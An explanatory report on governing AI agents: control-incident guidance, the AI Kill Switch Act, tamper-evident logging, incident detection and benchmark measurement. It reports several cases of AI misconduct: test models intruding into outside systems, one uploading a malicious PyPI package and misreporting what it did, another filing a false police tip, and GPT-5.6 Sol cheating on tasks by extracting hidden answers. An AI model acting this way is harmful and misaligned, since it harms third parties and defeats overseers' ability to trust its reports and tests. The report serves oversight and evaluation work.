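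The term "control incident" excludes prompt injection. If a firm's printer assistant buys 400 cartridges because of an instruction hidden in an email, the firm has a security problem but not a control incident. It may not yet be clear which of these it is when someone has to stop the assistant, so the firm should base its stop rules on what the agent is doing and classify the event later. "Significant" also has no threshold yet, and the agencies list severity scores as future work, so two organisations could count the same events differently.

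NIST, NSA and CISA say they wrote the practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, but that the practices "may also apply to deployers". For example, a small firm that deploys a printer assistant can use the advice on allowlists and drills, but not the advice on preserving model weights, because it has none.

### What the practices leave out

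In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the NIST publication is not intended for the companies whose systems an agent enters, and that the monitoring it recommends omits the identity layer, meaning the OAuth grants, tokens and program accounts through which an agent gains access. Parnes is chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in the matter.

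The complaint about victims is accurate. The document doesn't tell them how to detect an intruding agent or lock it out, mostly because the agencies set out to advise the companies running the agents. They do recommend that these companies send the notices in practice 8, provide channels for outsiders to report incidents and, according to National Law Review, share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Victims need separate guidance on detection and lockout because they have neither the model nor its logs.

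The document's scope is a weaker defence for leaving identity off the list of layers to monitor. An agent that uses a stolen but valid token can look normal to host and network monitors, in a laboratory test as much as in an office. The document does cover least privilege and the revocation of credentials, and ExecutiveGov notes that it refers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, but the list would be better if it included identity.

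In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries released other guidance for deployers, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. A personal blog, jcmunera.pages.dev, reports that it calls for short-lived credentials that are revoked as soon as a sub-task ends. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response and to write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Either NIST document would be a suitable place for advice to victims.

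### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed in the House of Representatives, would make some of this compulsory for the largest developers. They would have to be able to stop a model's inference (the computation that produces its output), cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

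If DHS determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which DHS would verify by audit or inspection. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations.

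DHS would have 90 days from enactment to make the rule that requires these capabilities, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdown. Companies might therefore have to build shutdown mechanisms before the standards for them were published.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include "loss of control", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The bill excludes red-teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) and other structured testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion, but that intrusion began in an internal evaluation and might not count as a covered incident.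 DHS could argue that breaking into another company's live systems is no longer a test, but the bill does not define structured testing. The text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, which may explain why the bill does not clearly cover it.

An event could also count under the bill's definition but not the October practices', or the reverse. The practices' definition of a control incident includes events during testing but excludes attacks by planted message. The bill excludes testing, but its definition of loss of control seems broad enough to include an agent that an attacker has diverted.

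### Stopping a model and stopping one deployment

The firm can stop its printer assistant without stopping other deployments by revoking the assistant's credentials. If the provider stops the model instead, every customer's agents that use it stop too, including those doing work that people urgently need. The firm's own problem may still continue, because the assistant's credentials remain valid, queued orders can still go through, and a harness that automatically switches to a backup model will carry on with the same task. A developer also can't switch off copies of a model that other people run on their own computers.

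Stopping the whole model makes sense if the fault is in the model itself, or if the provider can't separate the dangerous uses from the rest. The second happened in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

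The bill's power to suspend one account comes closest to stopping a single deployment. If a firm runs a hundred agents through one account, though, suspension would stop them all, so operators should give important deployments separate credentials with the model provider. Their contracts should also specify who may stop which agents, since IT Brew notes that when an agent is built into business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology can shut it off. The supplier cannot shut off the firm's assistant, but it can refuse the assistant's token, hold unshipped orders and telephone the firm.

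## Recording what an agent did

Suppose the supplier calls about an order for 400 cartridges that the office manager did not place. The firm may already have switched the assistant off. The two companies need records made at the time to find out what happened. They can't find out by running the assistant again, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs. Participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents named this variability as an obstacle to investigations, ExecutiveGov reports.

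### What a log has to contain

An outsider who knows nothing about the firm's systems should be able to reconstruct an action from its log. For the ordinary $180 order, the log would need the following.

| Field | Entry for the $180 order | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The ordering agent, and the assistant that delegated to it | Nobody can tell apart agents that share a credential |
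| Principal | The office manager, for the firm | Nobody knows who answers for the order |
| Permission used | Serial number of token 3: one order, up to $200 | A permitted order looks like an excessive one |
| Tool call | Place order, part number, four cartridges, $180 | The log shows that the agent acted, but not what it did |
| Result | Accepted, with the supplier's order number | A failed order looks like a completed one |
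| Time | 10:03:27, and the source of the clock | Investigators can't put two companies' records in sequence |
| Model version | Exact model name, and the version of the agent's instructions | Nobody can tell whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Refused attempts | A $240 order at 10:02, and the rule that blocked it | Attempts to exceed a limit stay hidden until one succeeds |

One refused order usually means little, but thirty at slightly different prices suggest that the agent is searching for the limit. To learn why an agent acted, an investigator also needs the text that the model had just read, or a reference to a stored copy. Without the email that contained a planted instruction, the firm can't tell whether the assistant was attacked or made a mistake, so it doesn't know whether it has had a control incident.

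A May memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now requires US federal agencies to synchronise their log timestamps with network time, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). If the firm's clock and the supplier's clock differ by two seconds and the agent takes two actions a second, matching the logs by timestamp could misplace an order by up to four actions. Matching them by an order number that appears in both is more reliable.

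Each entry should also describe a single event rather than summarize several. CISA's August guide to logging warns that summaries tend to be inadequate once an analyst starts to investigate, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

### The agent's account and the recipient's record

If the manager asks the assistant what it ordered, its answer may be wrong. The harness keeps a better record because it logs each tool call as it happens. But the harness belongs to the firm, and an agent with enough access to the computer could alter the harness's files. The supplier's order system is outside the agent's reach and records the orders it receives, whatever the agent intended. Parnes recommends using the receiving system's log as independent evidence.

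Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which a model's account of its actions was wrong. During a test, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In its written reasoning, it recognized that this would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, but concluded that the environment was a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. The registry was real, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An investigator who trusted the model's account would have recorded a harmless exercise and missed the live package in the registry's records.

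The supplier's record has weaknesses too. It cannot show whether the manager approved the order, and the supplier has a reason to claim that the order was for 400 cartridges if it wants to be paid for that many. Kroehl describes records that both parties sign, so that neither can later change the quantity alone. This requires both companies to run compatible software, and it does not help if they collude. It is simpler to compare the companies' separate logs and investigate any difference, such as 19 orders for the month in the firm's log and 20 in the supplier's.

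### Hash chains and hash trees

The Stop Rogue AI Act would call for tamper-proof logs. The usual techniques make a log tamper-evident, which means someone can still alter it but others can detect the change. These techniques rely on a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that changes if the text does. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

In a hash chain, the software computes a code for each entry from the entry's text and the code before it:

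*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*).

If someone changes entry 500 from 400 cartridges to 4, *h₅₀₀* changes, and so does every later code. But someone who controls the whole log can recompute all these codes, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. If the log no longer produces the code the auditor holds, the auditor knows someone has altered the log.

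A chain is slow to check because, to prove that an early entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the firm has to supply data for every later entry. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes every entry, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code remains, called the root.

With eight entries, a proof that entry 3 is in the log consists of three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn and compares the final result with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An agent that takes two actions a second would fill a log of that size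 in about six days.

The firm could still keep two versions of the log and give the supplier one root and the auditor another, so recipients should compare their roots. A tree also allows a short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, has used such trees since 2013.

The proof shows that an entry is in the log and has not changed since the firm shared the root, but not that the entry is true. If faulty software logs 4 cartridges when the agent ordered 400, all 20 hashes will still pass the check. The proof also does not show that the log is complete, because an action the software never logged leaves no gap in the tree. Numbering each request at the gateway would reveal entries that disappear between the gateway and the log. The recipients' records can reveal actions that bypassed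 the gateway.

### Formats for traces

A trace links the steps of one task across several programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, has conventions for tracing AI systems. The cartridge purchase would appear as a tree of timed steps called spans, with one span for the agent's whole run and a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. The conventions set standard names for fields that identify the agent, the model requested, the model that answered and the tool. Recording prompts, tool arguments and results is optional because they may contain sensitive information.

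In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so field names could change between versions. An operator should check the current label before writing the names into a contract, and record which version its software uses. W3C's Trace Context, a related standard finished in 2020, is more settled. It defines how one program passes a trace's identifier to the next, which would let the firm and the supplier match their records.

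Engineers mostly use traces to find faults and slow steps, and often keep only a sample to save money, but an audit log has to keep every consequential action. The 2025 conventions also had no dedicated field for the permission an agent used, so an operator would have to add one. Kroehl's signed records, whose roots the system periodically publishes on a public blockchain, are closer to what an auditor needs, but their format is specific to one company.

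### What NIST heard about monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes it hard to monitor AI systems once they are in use. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's AI centre held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted comments from the workshops by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The resulting six categories of monitoring cover whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects.

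The most relevant finding for operators of agents is that logs are fragmented. The cartridge purchase leaves records with the firm's authorisation server, the model provider, the ordering agent's host and the supplier, and no party holds them all. Participants also said that monitoring lacked trusted standards, that it was often unclear what to measure and that they could not see how outside applications used their data. Rao and colleagues add that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, which makes counts difficult to compare.

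The method shows which problems practitioners mention, but it can't measure how common or serious they are. Fewer comments and papers dealt with infrastructure, the category that includes logging, than with most other categories. The workshops also took place more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026.

NIST Internal Report 8621 covers the workshop on incidents, held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society. The report is based on presentations, panels and group discussions, so it includes opinions. According to ExecutiveGov, participants said that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, and they also wanted records of the model's reasoning. Such records could have triggered an alarm in the PyPI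 case, because the model mentioned a real attack in its reasoning, although it reached the wrong conclusion.

Participants also pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records that an investigator needs. NIST's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, proposed one stream of work on attacks against AI systems and another on harm from misuse and malfunction. The plans that MeriTalk and ExecutiveGov describe are broader:

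- SP 800-61, the guide to incident response, would gain a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other harmful unintended actions.
- SP 800-92, the guide to log management, might gain material on events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. The guide dates from 2006.
- SP 800-150, on sharing information about threats, might also change.
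- A new task group in NIST's AI consortium would work on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment.

NIST has set no deadlines for any of this, so an operator that needs a logging policy now will have to write its own.

### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

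The police and Anthropic both had some record of the tip. The police system had received it and marked it as spam, but the text was written as if by a person who had seen someone in the area. Anthropic could tell which model had sent the tip, but did not find it until September. Searching for broken rules might not have helped, because the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms.

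The intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also took a long time to surface. Anthropic disclosed three in July. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it began a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so their own logs had not alerted them either. A fourth intrusion, in January, was not discovered until August. The search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

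Someone who read transcripts only occasionally would probably have missed these cases. The July review covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them contained the three intrusions. Reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have given a reviewer about a 4% chance of opening one of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000. An automatic alert for any successful connection to an outside address would have been far more practical, because the models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

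Parnes reports delays of 84 days in an OpenAI incident involving Australia and about four months in one involving Google. These figures come from an opinion article, so they are less certain than the Philadelphia dates, which come from the police department's statement.

### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

A full log of the printer assistant would contain the firm's email, the supplier's prices and a timeline of the manager's working day. MeriTalk reports that participants in the May workshop thought keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators conflicted with protecting the sensitive information in them. Removing names does not always hide the user's identity. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing.

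One solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only a keyed hash of it in the log, which is a code computed from the text and a secret key. Without the key, a hash of something short, such as a phone number, would be easy to reverse by hashing every possible number. If the firm later has to erase the text, it deletes both the text and the key, and the rest of the log can still be verified. Kroehl uses this approach to reconcile permanent records with the right to erasure. Deleting the text limits investigators, since a search like Anthropic's needs the text itself. The firm could keep the text for a fixed period and then delete it, unless an investigation is under way.

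Storage costs also limit what an operator can keep. An agent that takes two actions a second generates 172,800 entries a day. If each entry includes its full text and takes 20 kilobytes, six months of records fill about 620 gigabytes, compared with about 31 gigabytes at one kilobyte per entry. An organisation can afford to store one agent's log, but it may have thousands of agents.

A 2021 memo told US agencies to keep far more log data, but 20 of 23 had failed to reach the required level by the August 2023 deadline, Federal News Network reports. OMB replaced that rule in a May 2026 memo, conceding that storing vast quantities of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the new minimum, as Help Net Security summarises it, logs must stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Records of the January intrusion could therefore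 already have moved to slower storage by August. In its guide, quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), CISA points out that keeping data is of little use if nobody can search it in time.

Trade secrets make companies reluctant to share logs. Participants in the 2025 workshops said that much of the relevant information was proprietary and that companies had little incentive to report incidents. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. Anthropic had said in July that it would publish one lightly redacted transcript but could not yet release more, because it had to protect the organisations affected. It was also discussing letting METR, the nonprofit evaluator, review all the transcripts.

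Giving an independent reviewer full access is a reasonable compromise if the company cannot choose what the reviewer sees or block the findings. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September, would create a five-member federal board to investigate major incidents. Smaller operators can agree on access in their contracts. Participants in the May workshop recommended clauses on audit rights, incident notification and evidence preservation. Under such a contract, the supplier could receive every log entry about its own orders, and an auditor could see the rest if the two companies disagreed.

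## How a standards body builds a measurement method for a new technology

A log can show that the printer assistant broke a purchasing rule last Tuesday, but not how often assistants of that kind break rules. An operator needs that rate to choose between two products. Two laboratories testing the same assistant may well report different rates because they gave it different tasks or counted violations differently. A standards body writes a test method to remove such differences, or at least measure them.

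A standards body first identifies the decision that the measurement will inform and specifies what to measure (the measurand). It then chooses a procedure and reference materials, estimates the uncertainty, and asks several laboratories to test the method on the same item. After publishing the method, it revises it as users find faults.

### The decision and the measurand

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises independent evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. It says they should then write down exactly what they intend to measure and what the definition leaves out. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

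For the printer assistant, "the rate of violations" is too loose. A usable measurand might be the share of purchasing tasks in which the agent places at least one order outside its written permission, given a stated model version, tools and instructions. Somebody still has to decide whether to count orders that the firm's policy check blocks. A firm with such a check cares mostly about orders that get through, while a developer trying to improve the agent also wants to count the attempts. Both definitions are reasonable, but they can give very different numbers for the same agent.

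In June 2026, METR published an estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks that depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it does not measure how long the agent runs. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. The model cheated often, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

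| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Tasks the model can complete within the rules |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Tasks on which METR did not detect cheating |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable | Tasks the model can get marked as complete by any means |

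The model and its test runs are the same in every row. The interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The usual rule is the most useful for an operator, since an agent that finishes a job by cheating has not done what the operator asked. METR considers none of the figures robust. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a test method would have to specify the wording as well as the scoring. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

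### The procedure and the reference material

A procedure specifies what every laboratory should hold constant. The network's guidance separates scoring an agent's output from obtaining it. Scoring should always follow the same criteria. Instructions may vary between models if the test aims to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. An operator buying a printer assistant wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, so the laboratories should also give every model the same instructions.

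A reference material is a sample whose properties are known well enough to check a measuring instrument. For example, laboratories check the pendulums used in the Charpy test by breaking steel bars of known strength. The nearest equivalent for software agents is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way to grade the answers. If the grading is faulty, correct answers can be marked wrong and counted as the agent's failures.

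SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies used widely to report progress in programming, had this problem. It contains 500 problems from open-source projects, each with hidden tests that decide whether a model's fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so many correct fixes failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

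Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set, so if no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The benchmark may partly explain why the leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and all the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. Because faulty tests lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, nobody can tell from a score how far the two errors cancel out.

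In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review that combined AI agents with a researcher's final judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%). Engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks counted 249 (34.1%). A model that failed all 200 could have scored at most 72.6%, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them. Some of the tests were too lenient, which explains part of the excess. Some models had also copied fixes from the projects' histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

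OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures are the benchmark's fault, so outside checks are useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, because a task with lenient tests is broken but easy to pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A standards body could catch many of these faults before publication by asking some people to solve every task from its description alone and others to try to pass without solving it.

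### One agent, five laboratories

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same thing. An interlaboratory comparison measures both.

Suppose that five laboratories each give the printer assistant 200 purchasing trials, and find violations in 8, 10, 12, 18 and 22 of them. The violation rates are 4, 5, 6, 9 and 11%, with an average of 7%. The standard deviation between the laboratories, which describes how far a typical result lies from the average, is

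√[(3² + 2² + 1² + 2² + 4²) / 4] = √8.5 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

Some of this would appear even if the laboratories did exactly the same thing, because 200 trials are only a sample of the agent's behaviour. With a true rate of 7% and independent trials, chance alone gives a standard deviation of

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 200) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

Independent sources of variation add up as squares. The part due to differences in set-up is therefore √(2.9² − 1.8²), or about 2.3 points.

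If the five laboratories were identical, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about 3% of the time, so real differences in set-up are likely. The size of those differences is much less certain. With only five laboratories, the 95% interval for the 2.9-point spread runs from about 1.7 to 8.4 points. Running 2,000 trials at each laboratory would cut the share due to chance to 0.6 points, but would reduce the total spread only to about 2.4.

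The laboratories have to find out what they are doing differently. They could begin by scoring the same recorded runs. If their counts disagree, the definition of a violation needs revising. If the counts agree, the difference probably comes from how they ran the agent. One laboratory may, for example, have used a later version of the model or let the agent retry after an error. They can then exchange one part of the set-up at a time until the results converge.

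Until they do, the method is too imprecise for many decisions. If a contract allowed a violation rate of at most 5%, two of the laboratories would pass this agent and three would fail it. By a common rule of thumb, two results differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time. Here, that limit is about 5 percentage points when one laboratory repeats its own test and about 8 points when two different laboratories run it. The method could distinguish an agent with a 2% rate from one with a 20% rate, but not 5% from 9%. Treating the whole exercise as one test of 1,000 trials would understate the uncertainty, giving a margin of error of about 1.6 points on the 7% average when the spread between laboratories implies about 3.6.

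A test is valid if it measures what the decision depends on, and agreement between laboratories doesn't show that it does. All five laboratories could agree on 7% and still mislead the buyer if their trials contained only simple orders but the firm's assistant will have to read emails from strangers. The network's guidance says that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate both validity and reproducibility. It divides validity into internal validity, which broadly means that the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, and external validity, which means that the result holds outside the test. The guidance also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily, and recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

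A comparison of this kind assumes that the laboratories are competent, which is what accreditation bodies check.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Face recognition went through all of these steps. US agencies had to decide where to use it, and the USA PATRIOT Act required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* lists four earlier rounds of testing, the first in 1994.

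Patrick Grother, who ran NIST's facial recognition tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that NIST needed two numbers to describe accuracy. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is how often it matches photographs of two different people. The false non-match rate is how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second, so a vendor that reported only one rate could make it look as good as the vendor liked by changing the threshold.

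Database searches need further error measures. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. A border gate that compares each traveller with one passport photograph will seldom make that mistake, but a search of 1.6 million people at the same threshold would return about 16 strangers. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore defines search errors by database size and threshold. For missed matches, the definition also depends on how many candidates someone examines. The report distinguishes investigation, which has no threshold, from identification, which has one, so the same software gets different error rates for the two uses.

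NIST tested the software on photographs that the developers had not seen, so they could not have trained it on them. In the 2006 round, the government supplied both the photographs and the test environment, and 22 organisations from ten countries submitted algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006*. Each new round was harder. The largest experiment in 1996 covered 1,196 people, and the largest in 2002 covered 37,437. By 2018, NIST was using more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

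In February 2017 NIST replaced the periodic rounds with a continuous test, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. Developers could submit an algorithm whenever it was ready, but no more than once every 120 days, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. The limit makes it harder for developers to tune software to the hidden photographs by trial and error. Participation grew from 16 developers in 2014 to more than 50 in 2018, according to Identity Week's *NIST evaluates face recognition identification algorithms*.

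The repeated rounds recorded large improvements. Live Science's *Feds* reports that the best algorithms failed to make a correct comparison 20% of the time in 2002, and that the 2006 test found them about 20 times better. For searches, ASIS International's *Good with Faces* (2019) gives failure rates of 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The last of these gains came with the industry's move to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning well suited to images, so NIST's tests did not produce it by themselves. NIST says that its evaluations fostered progress, which is plausible but hard to prove without knowing what developers would have done otherwise. The 2006 round also included high-resolution photographs, so some of the earlier gain may have come from better pictures. A body that repeats a test should keep some of the old material in each round so that it can distinguish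 improvements in the technology from changes in the test material.

Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) reported advice, based on the results, that organisations already using face recognition should consider upgrading or inviting new bids from suppliers, because replacing the algorithm alone could greatly reduce their errors.

Overall error rates still hid differences between demographic groups. The 2002 round had looked at sex and age, and in 2019, after 25 years of testing, NIST published a study of nearly 200 algorithms that also covered race or country of birth. When the software compared one photograph with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. NIST (2019) added that not every search algorithm had high false-positive rates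 across demographic groups, and that the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Buyers could therefore use these measurements to choose an algorithm that reduced the problem.

### What NIST has produced for AI so far

Agents are harder to test than face recognition algorithms in at least one respect, because an agent may take different actions each time it attempts the same task. A face recognition algorithm normally gives the same score each time it compares the same two photographs.

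NIST published a draft guideline, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Its three parts are about defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network builds on the draft but leaves agent evaluations out of its own guidance, partly because the software around the model and the isolated test environment need extra care. It refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on those points.

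According to DCOD, a French-language technology site, the draft's practical advice includes setting a budget for each agent, such as 500,000 tokens (here, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so that one agent doesn't win simply by using more computing power. It also recommends that evaluators put a unique string of characters in the test material so they can check later whether a model has trained on it.

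The draft would help the five laboratories mainly by specifying which settings to record, so that they could find out why their results differ. Because it lets evaluators choose many of the settings, two laboratories could both follow it and still report 4% and 11%.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University say they think the draft does too little for agents. They point out that it treats the number of runs per task mostly as a matter of cost, and argue that several runs should be a basic requirement. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, an operator can give those tasks to a person. If the other fails at random, it will succeed in all of five runs on only 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵), and nobody can predict which runs will fail. The researchers also ask evaluators to report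 the severity of failures, because an average gives a wrongly formatted answer the same weight as an unauthorised purchase. They are recommending their own framework, which they tested on 14 models with a limited set of benchmarks, and they call the findings preliminary, but the argument for repeated runs is sound without them.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) supplies some of the calculations. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in a particular test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider set of similar questions. An evaluator can be fairly sure of a system's benchmark accuracy but still very unsure of its generalized accuracy.

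For example, suppose one laboratory's 200 trials were 20 purchasing tasks run ten times each, and all 14 violations came from two tasks, seven from each. If the laboratory ran the same 20 tasks again, chance would move the result by about 1 point. If it drew 20 new tasks of the same kind, the result could easily move by about 5 points, because the new set might contain several tasks that produce violations or none. The earlier calculation of 1.8 points assumed that all trials were independent, so it would be wrong for both purposes.

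NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which other fields already use to separate such sources of variation. In a simple version, if *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*,

where *a* represents the ability of the model and *b* the ease of the question. NIST fitted models of this type to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On two groups of questions the models averaged about 83%, but in one group the results varied more from question to question, and in the other the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again. These are the two patterns of failure that the Princeton researchers want evaluators to tell apart. For many of the estimates, the method also gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simpler ones, at the price of more assumptions about the data.

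All three benchmarks consist of questions with answers to mark, and none involves an agent placing orders or changing files. For an agent test, the equation would also need a third term for the laboratory, and the five laboratories could estimate it from their results. The statistics can't show whether the tasks resemble the work an operator has in mind, which NIST lists as an open research problem.

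In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed for testing AI models on hidden data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can supply data that NIST keeps private, and developers can submit models for NIST to test on it. NIST plans to publish each score with its uncertainty. The testbed opened with three tests and results from one model, but NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

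AITE could give agent testing a neutral host and common measures, as the face recognition programme did for its field. So far its tests cover quantum devices, genomics and events in video, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes as image analysis, so an operator could not use them to compare printer assistants. NIST also warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

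In August NIST also published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage framework for organisations that want to build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). A firm could use it to design a test around its own purchasing rules, which should make the result more valid for that firm. The supplier could not compare that result with one from another customer's test unless both tests measured the same quantity by the same procedure.

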